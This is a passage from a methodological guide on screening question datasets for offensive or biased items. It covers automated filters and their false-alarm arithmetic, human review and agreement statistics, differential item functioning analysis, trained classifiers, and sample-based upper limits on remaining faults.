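Newer models still differ from human readers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the ten questions that people had answered about social media comments. On 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, all nine models were more inclined to rate comments as hateful than the median person was. They applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly than people did, but were generally less likely to mark a comment as dehumanising a group or calling for violence,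 which is a good reason to ask narrow questions.

The prompt matters too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of its questions, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag comments. Compared with human raters, and allowing for each model's general strictness, all nine were more likely to flag comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. These results come from social media comments, not exam questions, but a screener should still keep the prompt fixed and test it on items about several groups.

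A model can flag harmless text even when it contains no offensive terms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) collected up to 5,000 such errors per model, all on comments of fewer than ten words. Answer options are often that short, so a language model should judge them together with the question. If the model refuses to judge an item, the screener should record it as unchecked, because refusals are most likely on the items that matter most.

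Any tool should first be tested on similar material. In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) put harmful stories into about 1,900 school arithmetic problems without changing the calculations. A screener could run a tool over the altered and original problems to measure its detection rate and false alarms. The detection rate would probably be too optimistic, since the stories involve things like bomb making and child abuse, which are easier to spot than a stereotype about hill villagers.

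### Pictures

A nudity classifier is an image model that scores how likely a picture is to be pornographic. Some versions mark exposed body parts instead. These tools can find explicit photographs that came into a dataset from the web. They are also likely to flag labelled drawings of the reproductive organs, classical paintings and photographs of breastfeeding, because a picture alone does not show whether the nudity is necessary to the question. They do not detect racist caricatures or slurs written on a wall.

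To cover those cases, a screener can run OCR on the pictures and check the text, then give each picture and its question to a language model that accepts images. The false alarm rate may be low if the pictures are ordinary. *PGuard* reports average rates of 0.11 to 0.60 per cent for harmless queries that combine text and pictures. But everyday traffic probably contains few anatomical drawings, so the rate could be much higher for a biology dataset.

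Some dataset makers have relied on labels from the people who supplied the pictures. For *Understanding Aesthetics with Language*, Vera Nieto, Celona and Fernandez-Labrador (2022) collected 73,965 photographs from a Reddit forum whose rules require posters to mark nudity. They kept these marks so that users could filter the pictures, but the dataset was too large to check every post against the rules. A separate automatic check flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the comments as offensive, but this figure does not show how many nude photographs are unmarked.

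Many question datasets have few enough pictures for a person to look at them all. ScienceQA's 10,332 items with pictures would fill about 207 pages of 50 small images each. A person can scan these pages for nudity in a day, though small details and writing need a closer look.

### Why most flags are wrong when problems are rare

Suppose a dataset has 20,000 items, and 40 of them are bad. A tool that detects 80 per cent of bad items and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones will flag 32 of the bad items and about 399 of the 19,960 good ones. Reviewers then have about 431 items to read, of which about 7 per cent are bad, and the 8 bad items the tool missed remain in the dataset.

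Moving the threshold changes both rates together. The rates below are invented, but any scorer has a similar trade-off.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Precision | Bad items missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 50% | 0.2% | 20 | 40 | 33% | 20 |
| High | 80% | 2% | 32 | 399 | 7% | 8 |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 36 | 998 | 3% | 4 |
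| Very low | 95% | 10% | 38 | 1,996 | 2% | 2 |

The very high threshold misses half of the problems, but it looks best to a reviewer who sees only the flagged items, because a third of them are bad. Each further step down requires more reading per bad item found. Going from the high to the low threshold finds 4 more bad items and adds 603 items to read, about 150 for each bad one. The next step finds 2 more, with 500 items to read for each. Even so, one person can read the 1,034 items flagged at the low threshold in less than nine hours at 30 seconds each, which seems reasonable for a dataset that many people will use.

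The assumed false alarm rate of 2 per cent may be too low. At Llama Guard's rate of 6.4 per cent on clinical queries, a tool would flag 1,277 good items. Even if it found 39 of the 40 bad ones, precision would be only 3 per cent.

A second tool can reduce the number of flagged items that people have to read. Suppose a language model rechecks the 431 flagged items, keeps 90 per cent of the bad ones and dismisses 90 per cent of the good ones. About 29 bad and 40 good items remain, and precision rises to 42 per cent. But the number of missed bad items rises from 8 to 11, because the model wrongly dismisses about 3 and does not check the 8 that the first tool failed to flag.

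If reviewers instead read everything that either tool flags, the detection rate goes up. If the tools' errors were unrelated, two tools that each detect 80 per cent would together miss 4 per cent of the bad items, or one or two of the 40. In practice the errors are probably related, because a polite stereotype is hard for both a toxicity scorer and a guard model to detect. In the worst case, both miss the same 8 items. To estimate what all the checks missed, someone has to read a sample of the items that no tool flagged.

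### What filters remove besides harmful content

When 399 of 431 flags are false alarms, a team that deletes every flagged item discards more than twelve good questions for each bad one. Losing 399 of 20,000 items would hardly matter if they were a random selection, but filters make more mistakes on some subjects and groups than on others.

Most of the evidence comes from web text. Arnett and colleagues cite research showing that blocking pornographic content also removes some text by or about LGBTQ+ people and some text in African American English. Ungless and colleagues report that word lists can remove reclaimed slurs and the names that queer people use for themselves. They also cite evidence that hate speech detectors such as Google's Perspective API are biased against content by and about marginalised groups. Filters meant to remove text in the wrong language can also discard dialects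 associated with ethnic minorities.

Textbooks contain less slang and fewer reclaimed slurs, so the effect may be smaller there. But questions about minorities often deal with slavery, persecution or discrimination, subjects on which filters make mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 items are about the history of a minority, and the filter wrongly flags 60 of them. If it also flags 1.7 per cent of the other good items, its overall false alarm rate is still only 2 per cent. Yet deleting everything it flags would remove 30 per cent of the questions about that minority's history and make the dataset's social bias worse.

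A screener can detect uneven false alarms by calculating the false alarm rate for each subject and each group that the items mention. A person should decide whether to delete each flagged item. If a dataset is too large for that, the team should at least compare how often each group appears before and after filtering.

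## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Human reviewers make the final decision about flagged items and also have to look for problems the software missed, so the reliability of a screening depends on how well they do both. Researchers have checked reviewers by giving them questions with known faults and by comparing their verdicts with how well different groups of people answered the same questions.

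### A sound procedure

Reviewers first need training on the written criteria. *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development*, a study of expert reviewers, found that they do not always receive training or adequate guidance, and that the insensitive content they meet is mostly subtle. A dataset team can train its reviewers on the borderline items it used to test the criteria. The practice set should include acceptable items that look bad, such as anatomy questions and quotations from slave owners, because reviewers who practise only on bad items are likely to flag too much.

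In a dataset project, the readers should be people who did not extract or reword the questions. Raymond, Southwick and Zhang (2021) describe how the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes exam questions for future American lawyers, sends its new questions to an outside team that has never seen them before and judges them against a written list.

Two people should read each item without seeing each other's verdicts, and then discuss it. In the bias reviews that the Center for Applied Linguistics runs for its language tests (CAL, 2018), reviewers raise problems and propose solutions as a group. This is a good way to improve a question, but if the discussion comes first, one confident member can sway the others, and nobody can tell afterwards how often the readers would have agreed on their own. A second reader doubles the work, but the 1,034 items flagged at the low threshold in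 the earlier example would still take only about 17 hours in total.

Reviewers should see the whole item with its subject and answer key, but not the filter's score, which could influence them. The team should also mix some unflagged items into each batch so that reviewers do not assume every item is suspect.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which two readers agree is misleading when nearly all items are acceptable. In this invented example, two pairs of readers each judge 1,000 items.

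| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both readers flag | 20 | 0 |
| Only the first reader flags | 10 | 15 |
| Only the second reader flags | 20 | 15 |
| Neither flags | 950 | 970 |
| Agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | −0.02 |

The readers in pair 2 never flagged the same item, yet they agree as often as those in pair 1. Cohen's kappa shows the difference because it corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

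kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In pair 1, the first reader flags 3 per cent of items and the second flags 4 per cent. If they flagged items at random at these rates, both would flag 0.12 per cent of items (0.03 × 0.04) and neither would flag 93.12 per cent (0.97 × 0.96), so chance agreement is 93.24 per cent. Observed agreement is 97 per cent, which gives a kappa of (0.97 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

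Many researchers treat values above about 0.6 as good, but kappa also depends on how common the flags are. If both readers had flagged half the items and still agreed on 97 per cent, kappa would be 0.94. A team should therefore report the four counts as well as kappa. It should also calculate kappa for each category, since readers may agree about slurs but disagree about stereotypes. Even the expert reviewers in *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development* agreed only modestly, so a low value in a team's first trial would not be surprising.

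### Disagreements and the choice of readers

When two readers disagree, they should compare the words each relied on. Either may then change their verdict, but the team should keep the original verdicts for calculating kappa, which measures agreement between independent readings. If the readers still disagree, a third person decides and writes down the reason.

A majority vote is a poor way to settle such cases, because one reader may know something that the others do not. Hambleton and Rodgers (1995), in *Item Bias Review*, describe a question that asked pupils which object's name began with the same sound as "hand". The right answer was "heart", but Black pupils more often chose the car, because "hog" was Black American slang for a car. They were marked wrong even though they could match the sounds. Two readers who did not know the slang would have agreed that the question was fine.

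This is the main argument for a varied panel. The bar examiners' question-writing committees include practising lawyers, judges and law teachers, and vary in race, gender and region. Members from different regions can catch words such as "muffler", which means a scarf in some parts of the United States. A team screening Taiwanese exam questions would want readers from Taiwan's indigenous peoples as well as its Han Chinese majority.

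Reading flagged items can be unpleasant because they concentrate the worst material in the dataset. Reviewers should know beforehand what they may see and be free to decline a category without explaining why. Short sessions help, and so does keeping pictures small and blurred until the reviewer enlarges them. If the panel has one Muslim member, the team should not send that person every anti-Muslim item. The team also needs a plan for sexual images of children. Even storing or forwarding one is a crime in many countries, so a reviewer who finds one should stop, make no copy and tell a named person who knows the legal duties.

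### Tests with known faults

In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees* (Engelhard and colleagues, 1999), 39 working members of a review committee received training and then judged 75 questions whose faults the researchers already knew. The faults fell into eight cultural categories, such as unfairly favouring males or females, and eight technical ones, such as factual errors. Accuracy ranged from 83 to 94 per cent and differed significantly between reviewers. It was higher for cultural faults than for technical ones.

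These figures are encouraging, but accuracy differs from the detection rate. If each question had one fault and the reviewers had to answer yes or no for all 16 categories, a reviewer who always answered "no" would be right 94 per cent of the time. The reviewers also knew they were in a study of faulty questions, so they may have been more alert than someone who has read 300 harmless arithmetic problems in a row.

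A team can measure its readers' detection rate by planting bad items in their batches. If a reader finds 24 of 30 planted items, the reader's detection rate for faults of that kind is about 80 per cent. The planted faults should be as subtle as the real ones, or the measured rate will be too high.

A reader may flag few items because they don't notice the faults, or because they notice them and think them too minor to flag. Signal detection analysis separates these two explanations. It converts the detection rate and the false alarm rate into z-scores (positions on a normal curve) and subtracts one from the other:

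d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling bad items from good ones. A reader who flags 90 per cent of bad items and 20 per cent of good ones has a d′ of about 2.1, and so does a reader who flags 50 per cent of bad items and 1.7 per cent of good ones. The second reader is just as perceptive but much more reluctant to flag, and discussing when to flag an item may be enough to correct that. A reader with a low d′ needs more training or should do other work.

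In *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests*, Grand, Golubovich and colleagues (2013) used this kind of analysis to study students who looked for insensitive questions in the kind of ability tests employers use. The students' accuracy and readiness to flag questions both varied slightly with their demographic background. Other individual characteristics better predicted how well a student reviewed.

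So a team cannot assume that a woman will spot every sexist item or that a man will miss it. A varied panel can still be useful, because the study's results are averages over many questions, which can hide the occasional item, like the one about the "hog", that only some readers understand. The students were also not professional reviewers. It is probably best to invite candidates from varied backgrounds and choose among them by their results on a trial set.

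### Differential item functioning

Planted faults can test reviewers only on problems that somebody has already recognised. Educational researchers can also check reviewers' judgements against test-takers' answers. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly.

The most widely used way to look for it is the Mantel-Haenszel method. Analysts call the group they are concerned about the focal group and the other one the reference group. They sort everyone into bands by total test score, which stands in for ability, and compare the two groups within each band. For each band,

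- A is the number of people in the reference group who answered the item correctly, and B the number who did not;
- C is the number of people in the focal group who answered it correctly, and D the number who did not;
- T is the total number of people in the band.

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines all the bands, with Σ standing for the sum over them:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T).

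Suppose that in one band 80 of 100 people in the reference group and 60 of 100 in the focal group answer correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 80 to 20, or 4, in the reference group and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the focal group. The odds ratio is 4 / 1.5, or 2.67. The formula gives the same result: (80 × 40 / 200) / (20 × 60 / 200) = 16 / 6. With more bands, the analyst adds up the numerators (16 in this band) and the denominators (6 in this band) separately before dividing.

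An odds ratio of 1 means no DIF, but the scale is lopsided, since an equally strong effect in the other direction would give 0.375. ETS therefore converts it to what it calls the delta scale:

delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio).

Here delta is about −2.3. The minus sign means the item is harder for the focal group than for equally able people in the reference group. ETS treats values between −1 and 1 as negligible (level A), values from 1 to 1.5 in either direction as moderate (level B), and values beyond 1.5 in either direction as large (level C). The result must also be statistically significant to count as B or C. If the other bands looked similar, this item would be at level C.

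The gap between two groups on a question can look very different once people are matched by their test scores. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, analyses the answers of 755 females and 745 males to a mathematics test of 31 questions. On one question the males did better by 7.6 percentage points, but the DIF was negligible, with a delta of −0.51. On another the females did better by only 3.1 points, but the DIF was moderate, with a delta of 1.03. The males scored slightly higher on the whole test, so a small lead for the females was more unusual than a larger one for the males.

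DIF does not prove that an item is unfair. *Differential Item Functioning In Licensure Tests* (Plake, 1995) gives the example of a licensing exam for a profession with several specialties. People trained in one specialty will do better on its questions than others with the same total score, yet those questions may belong on the exam. Someone still has to read the item and decide whether the difference comes from a fault in it.

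### Reviewers' verdicts compared with DIF

Reviewers' flags mostly do not match statistical ones, which suggests that reviewers cannot reliably tell from the wording which items are unfairly difficult for a group. *A Comparison of a Statistical and Subjective Procedure to Ascertain Item Validity* (1980) applied both methods to an elementary school achievement test and found little agreement about which items were biased. The study recommended that test developers back up reviewers' choices with statistics. Its statistical flags may have been less reliable than modern ones, because it predates the use of the Mantel-Haenszel method to detect biased items.

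Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item Functioning*, compared the English and French versions of two Canadian tests for sixth-grade pupils. For each test, they sampled the answers of 2,200 pupils who took it in English and 2,200 who took it in French. They counted an item as having differential item functioning (DIF) if at least two of three statistical methods put it at level B or C. In mathematics, 7 of 50 items met this criterion, as did 26 of 49 in social studies.

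Two translators then independently turned the French tests back into English. The three researchers compared these versions with the original, first separately and then together, and looked at the statistics before deciding their final ratings. They found a difference in meaning in only 2 of the 7 mathematics items and 6 of the 26 in social studies. In one mathematics item, the English version used a 12-hour clock and the French one a 24-hour clock, which made two of the wrong answers obviously wrong.

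The reviewers found no difference in translation that could explain the DIF in the other 25 items. One possible cause is that the French social studies test was 24 per cent longer, so pupils had more to read, which is hard to see in any single item. The statistics may also be wrong, because every comparison uses the total score to measure ability, and that score is a doubtful measure when more than half the items on a test have DIF. The study shows that unequal difficulty is hard to explain, but it did not test how well people recognise stereotypes, because the reviewers were looking for translation errors.

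*Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, by Lin and Steedle, describes how ACT, the company behind a major American college admission test, reviews all new questions for bias and then tries them out on real test-takers. If a question shows DIF, content experts of varied gender and ethnicity look for a reason, but "practically none" of these reviews find one. Some of the flagged mathematics questions contain only numbers and symbols.

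Many of the flags may be due to chance. Lin and Steedle examined about 10,200 questions that ACT tried out in 2019 and 2020. About 6 per cent showed moderate or large DIF by gender, and a similar share did by ethnicity. They also simulated English tests in which no question had DIF, and the method still flagged up to nearly 4 per cent of questions. Other flags probably reflect real patterns that no reader could see in the wording. For example, in all four subjects, easier questions tended to favour women and harder questions tended to favour men.

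Reviewers may also understand the cause of DIF and find nothing wrong with it. *Comparison of English and Spanish Translations of a National Certification Examination* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2014) reports 33 items with DIF between the two language versions. Reviewers judged none of them biased, because the differences were related to what the exam was meant to measure.

### Whether low agreement discredits human review

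Defenders of fairness review reply that reviewers judge whether an item is offensive or gives a distorted picture of a group, while DIF measures whether it is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. Hambleton and Rodgers report that some researchers think judges can assess an item's fairness but cannot detect bias in this statistical sense. They add that demeaning material may not make an item harder, though it can put people off and so lower their performance.

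The invented problem about the nurse and her 12 patients shows why this is plausible. Boys and girls can multiply 12 by 3 equally well whether the nurse is a woman or a man, so a dataset in which every nurse is female and every engineer is male could have no DIF. Similarly, a reader can reject the option about thieving hill villagers without finding the question any harder.

A second study by Grand and colleagues adds some experimental support. They gave people tests that contained insensitive questions, which showed no DIF between men and women. A reviewer who flagged these questions would have disagreed with the statistics but been right about the content. The questions also did not make people react more negatively to the test, which weakens the case for fairness review as a way to avoid upsetting test-takers. The case for removing a stereotype from a dataset does not depend on such reactions,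 because a model can learn the stereotype whether or not it upsets anyone.

*Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) sets out four views of fairness from the professional standards for American testing: equal treatment during the test, absence of measurement bias, access to what the test measures, and valid interpretation of each person's score. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis mainly addresses measurement bias, but it can fail to detect it. Briggs points out that if every item on a test is biased against a group, the total score is biased too, and matching people by that score hides the bias.

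ACT's figures also come from questions that had already passed a bias review. If that review had removed the items with visible faults, the remaining DIF would come from causes people can't see. The second panel's failure to find reasons for the DIF is therefore weak evidence against the first review. To test the first review properly, ACT would have to try out the rejected questions too.

The reply works well for slurs, demeaning claims and stereotypes. It is much weaker for the category "unneeded knowledge" in the sample criteria, because a reviewer who flags an item there is predicting that some groups will find it unfairly difficult, which is what DIF measures. Hambleton and Rodgers mention a question that asks pupils to compare the weights of several objects, including a football. It could be harder for girls who have seldom handled one, but a reviewer can only guess whether it is. Reviewers'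 flags in this category should count as suspicions, and the absence of a flag is poor evidence that all groups find an item equally hard. The reply also doesn't show that reviewers find most of the offensive content. Evidence for that has to come from testing reviewers on items with known faults, as Engelhard and colleagues did.

### Why a scraped dataset seldom allows a DIF analysis

A DIF analysis needs each person's group, their answer to the item, and their answers to enough other items to estimate their ability. Textbook-derived datasets normally contain only the questions and answer keys. Running several language models on the questions does not supply the missing data, because DIF compares groups of people.

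Measuring DIF also requires many people. Plake suggests about 100 per group for the Mantel-Haenszel method and at least 1,000 people for some more elaborate models. ACT requires at least 200 per group and 500 in total, and aims for about 1,000 answers to each question. The example above has only 200 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for delta runs from about −3.8 to −0.8, so the true DIF could be very large or negligible.

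Even ACT cannot analyse each ethnic minority separately in these trials, because no single group would reach the minimum. It instead combines Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander test-takers. If a question is unfairly hard for one of these groups and unusually easy for another, the two effects can cancel out in the combined results.

Collecting 1,000 answers to each item in a dataset of 20,000 would require 400,000 people to answer 50 questions each. It is more realistic to ask the exam board that wrote the questions whether it has already analysed them for DIF. Its results would apply only to the original wording and the groups that the board compared.

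## Models trained to find unfair test questions

Test publishers keep records of the questions their reviewers rejected. A model trained on these records might learn to recognise unfair questions, including kinds that no written rule describes. At best, though, it will reproduce the reviewers' judgement. If they missed a fault in a question, the model learns to accept similar questions.

### A small study at ETS

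Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, collected 601 texts that versions of GPT had written for an English proficiency test. ETS's experts had already rejected all of them for various reasons, so ETS was free to publish them. The experts then marked the 118 that had a fairness issue. Of these, 57 required special knowledge, 74 had upsetting content, and some had both. The paper's example of special knowledge is a question about the Eras Tour, which is hard to answer for someone who has never heard of Taylor Swift. Its example of upsetting content mentions a man in hospital with Covid-19.

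These two groups roughly match "unneeded knowledge" and "upsetting detail" in the sample criteria. The study contains little about slurs or stereotypes, which were rare in the texts.

The team compared three methods:

- **Fine-tuned classifiers.** These are small language models that the team trained further on the experts' decisions. After setting texts aside for testing, it had about 439 to train on, and only 55 of them had a fairness issue.
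- **Topic filters.** Software sorts texts into groups by subject, and a person marks the risky groups. The filter flags a new text if the nearest group is a risky one.
- **Prompts.** GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, judges each text by written instructions.

The team tuned the methods on a validation set of 48 texts, half of them with a fairness issue. They gave GPT-4 a generic prompt saying that a text should be fair, contain nothing biased, toxic or unethical, and not involve special skills, culture or negative emotion. GPT-4 found none of the 24 texts with a fairness issue, and a longer version of the prompt did no better. The team attributes this to the texts' ordinary subjects, such as a concert or an illness, which few people would object to outside a test.

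A prompt with eight short ETS rules found 6 of the 24 texts, while a summary of ETS's full guidelines, about five times as long, found only 1. The best of the basic prompts found 14. It listed 13 things to avoid, including golf, cruises, car accidents and Fahrenheit temperatures, and the team had written it after looking at which texts the experts flagged.

The team then improved the prompts by adding three examples each of flagged and acceptable texts, with explanations, and by having GPT-4 rewrite the instructions whenever they led to a wrong verdict on a training text. After too many rewrites, the prompts became unwieldy and self-contradictory, so the team recommends using only 6 to 20 training texts for the rewriting step.

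The final tests used 48 more texts of the same question types and 66 texts of two new types, conversations and replies to written requests. The table gives detection rates, with the results of both tests combined for special knowledge and upsetting content.

| Method | Known question types | New question types | Special knowledge | Upsetting content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned classifier (DeBERTa) | 42% | 13% | 8% | 75% |
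| Topic filter based on the texts | 29% | 27% | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4, generic prompt | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, eight rules | 21% | 27% | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-4, list of 13 things | 54% | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-4, same list with examples and rewriting | 71% | 13% | 24% | 59% |

The last method did best on the known question types, where it found 17 of 24 flagged texts, but it found only 2 of 15 on the new types. The same list without examples or rewriting found 7 of those 15, but it also wrongly flagged 8 of the 51 acceptable texts. Tuning the prompt to the known types seems to have made it worse at finding flagged texts of other types.

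The mix of issues may explain part of the drop. Special knowledge was an issue in 11 of the 15 flagged texts of the new types, but in only 46 of the other 103. Most of the methods had more trouble with special knowledge than with upsetting content. DeBERTa found 8 per cent of the special knowledge cases and 75 per cent of the upsetting content cases. (The paper's text once gives the 75 per cent figure for special knowledge, but its table and the sentences that follow contradict this.) Texts about illness and accidents share many words, so a model can learn to spot them from a few dozen examples. Special knowledge can involve any singer, holiday or unit of measurement, so a new case may not resemble earlier ones.

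The figures for each kind of issue are only a rough guide because they don't fully match the overall results. For example, the generic prompt found one flagged text among the known types but scores zero for both kinds of issue.

GPT-4 with the tuned prompt also wrongly flagged 3 of the 24 acceptable texts of the known types, a false alarm rate of 12.5 per cent. Its precision was 85 per cent in that test, where half of the texts had a fairness issue. In a dataset with 0.5 per cent bad items, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of only about 3 per cent. This estimate is rough because three errors are too few to measure the false alarm rate well.

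The study doesn't settle whether prompts are better than fine-tuned classifiers in general, because 55 flagged texts are very few to train on. For biased wording in doctors' notes, *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) recommends fine-tuning.

### A large study of state tests

Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, used a far larger set of decisions, covering 52,759 questions written for American state tests in English and mathematics. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34 per cent of these questions, for reasons that included bias, unsuitable difficulty, mistakes in the content and corrupted data. The model therefore learned to predict rejection for any reason, not just bias.

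The classifier first has a very small general model, Qwen3-0.6B, write a two-sentence critique of the question. The instructions for the critique cover ambiguity, difficulty, cultural or demographic bias and grammar, among other things. One copy of DeBERTa, a larger version than ETS used, then converts the question and its answer options into 1,024 numbers, and a second copy does the same for the critique. A final network combines both sets into a probability of rejection, and the classifier flags the question if it is at least 0.5.

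Maeda and Lu trained the classifier on about 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on a separate 10 per cent. They put all questions about the same passage in the same set, so that the classifier was not tested on passages used in training.

| Questions | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 77% | 21% | 70% |
| English | 0.5 | 49% | 17% | 54% |
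| Both subjects | 0.5 | 64% | 19% | 63% |
| Both subjects | 0.25 | 90% | 58% | 45% |

Here a "bad" question is one that the programme had rejected, for whatever reason. Training clearly improved detection. When Maeda and Lu asked Qwen3-0.6B to accept or reject each question without training it, it rejected 17 per cent of both the bad and the good questions, which is no better than chance. The trained classifier detected 64 per cent of the bad questions with the critiques and 56 per cent without them, with almost the same false alarm rate.

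The classifier missed most of the questions that a screener would want to find. It flagged 75 per cent of the questions that the programme had abandoned because it had no suitable place for them, and 66 per cent of those with poor statistics, such as extreme difficulty, but only 27 per cent of those rejected for bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. About nine in ten questions in this last group were English questions, and the classifier also flagged 17 per cent of the acceptable English questions, so it was only slightly more likely to flag a biased question than a good one.

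Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would presumably catch more of the biased questions, but at that setting the classifier flags 69 per cent of the acceptable English questions, so a team would still have to read most of the dataset.

The 27 per cent figure is uncertain. Only roughly 340 of the rejected questions in the test (19 per cent) had a usable reason on record. These were divided among nine reasons, so the number rejected for bias must be small.

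Maeda and Lu also left out reading passages, pictures, tables and answer keys. If the programme rejected a question because of a demeaning passage, the classifier may have received only something like "What is the author's main point?", from which no reader could identify the fault. Maeda and Lu also suggest another explanation, that such judgements need cultural knowledge that is hard to learn from the wording of questions. The study cannot separate the two explanations, but a dataset maker can at least avoid the first problem by giving the model the whole item.

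The critiques should not be used as reasons for flagging a question. For one acceptable third-grade English question, the critique mentioned no ambiguity or bias, yet adding it raised the probability of rejection from 0.33 to 0.77.

### Predicting DIF from the wording

A model might be able to predict a question's DIF from its text, without test-takers' answers. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained DeBERTa on 42,180 state test questions for which they had pupils' answers. They compared eight pairs of groups and calculated R², the share of the variation in DIF that the predictions explain, for each pair. R² ranged from 0.04 for Native American and white pupils to 0.32 for girls and boys.

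They also estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. Many of the influential words were ordinary terms from the subject being tested, such as "summarize" and "equation". Words that predicted an advantage for girls tended to come from writing questions, perhaps because girls write better than boys with the same total score. If so, the questions measure a real difference in skill, and removing them would make the test worse. Maeda and Lu think such patterns may explain why reviewers so often find no fault in questions with DIF, as ACT's panels did.

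Names such as "John" and "Karen" tended to favour white pupils, and in one question the phrase "dog walks" favoured pupils without disabilities, some of whom may find it easier to imagine the situation. But "a", "two" and "is" were also among the influential words. When Maeda and Lu trained the same model twice from different random starting points, the influence of each word correlated only moderately between the two versions (0.60).

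Predictions this weak can help reviewers choose which questions to read first, but they cannot replace a DIF analysis. They are also based on American pupils' answers, and a question that is harder for one group in the United States may not be harder for any group in Taiwan or Brazil.

### Tests of newer models

General models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and a current one would probably do better on ETS's texts, but few studies have tested newer models directly on this task, and those studies are small. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items* (Kim, Khalil and Shin, 2025), a human expert and four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.5-preview and o3-mini, used the same guidelines to rate 18 questions for pupils in grades 7 and 8. The models mostly gave the highest of three ratings and hardly ever the lowest, while the expert gave the lowest to about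 one question in nine. The expert also objected to culturally one-sided content that the models had missed.

One expert and 18 questions provide only weak evidence that models are too lenient. But Sachdeva and Boudol found that the newer models they tested were more likely than people to call a social media comment hateful. Strictness is therefore likely to vary with the model, the material and the instructions.

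*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) compared a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, with a simple automatic rule. Both scored 52 questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of factual knowledge, on six criteria of cultural fairness. They agreed on whether the answer depends on English-language sources for 98.1 per cent of the questions, but agreed on whether the question excludes knowledge passed on by word of mouth for only 25.0 per cent.

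Neither figure shows how accurate the model was. The rule had given every question the same score for English-language sources, so the model could reach 98.1 per cent by giving that score every time. On word-of-mouth knowledge, two human raters agreed fairly well after discussing their differences, so the model or the rule must often have disagreed with them. A team that tests a model for its own screening should compare the model's output with human decisions, not with the output of another program.

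### Starting without past decisions

Most makers of question datasets have no archive of rejected questions. They could train a model on ETS's published texts, but it would learn rules meant for an English test. The 13-point list that worked best for ETS rules out disease, viruses and specialised vocabulary, so applying it to a biology dataset would flag questions on much of the subject.

Collecting enough reviewers' decisions from scratch to train a model is slow. If 0.5 per cent of items are bad, reviewers would have to read about 11,000 randomly chosen items to find 55 bad ones, the number ETS had for training. Reading only items that a filter has flagged is quicker, but a model trained on those decisions would learn little about the faults that the filter misses.

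Writing a few examples into the prompt is a more practical start. In ETS's validation set, adding three flagged and three acceptable examples to the generic prompt raised the number of flagged texts it caught from 0 to 11 of 24. The same approach found almost nothing with the new question types, so a team's prompt should include examples of every question type in its dataset. The team should also try several sets of examples, because Muntean and Betts (2025) found in *Addressing Few-Shot LLM Classification Instability Through Explanation-Augmented Distillation* that a large model's results in sorting exam questions varied notably with the examples it received.

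The team can then measure detection separately for each category and question type, using items that its own reviewers have judged and that do not appear in the prompt. A model that does well can rank items so that reviewers read the most suspicious ones first. Neither study supports treating the items a model passes as free of bias. Reviewers should also record a reason for every verdict from the first day, so that a later version of the dataset has the training data this one lacks.

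## How many questions to read, and what "none found" proves

After software and reviewers have found what they can, a team usually estimates how many bad items may be left by reading a random sample, in which every item has the same chance of selection. Finding no bad items in the sample doesn't prove that the dataset is clean. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial comes to harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how many patients they studied. For a dataset, the equivalent questions are how thoroughly the reviewers checked the sample and how many items they read.

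### The upper limit from a clean sample

If a share p of a large dataset is bad, a randomly chosen item is good with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen items are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

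upper limit = 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30, though even at 20 it gives 15 per cent, close to the exact answer of 14. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in a larger series and 12 in 100 in a smaller one.

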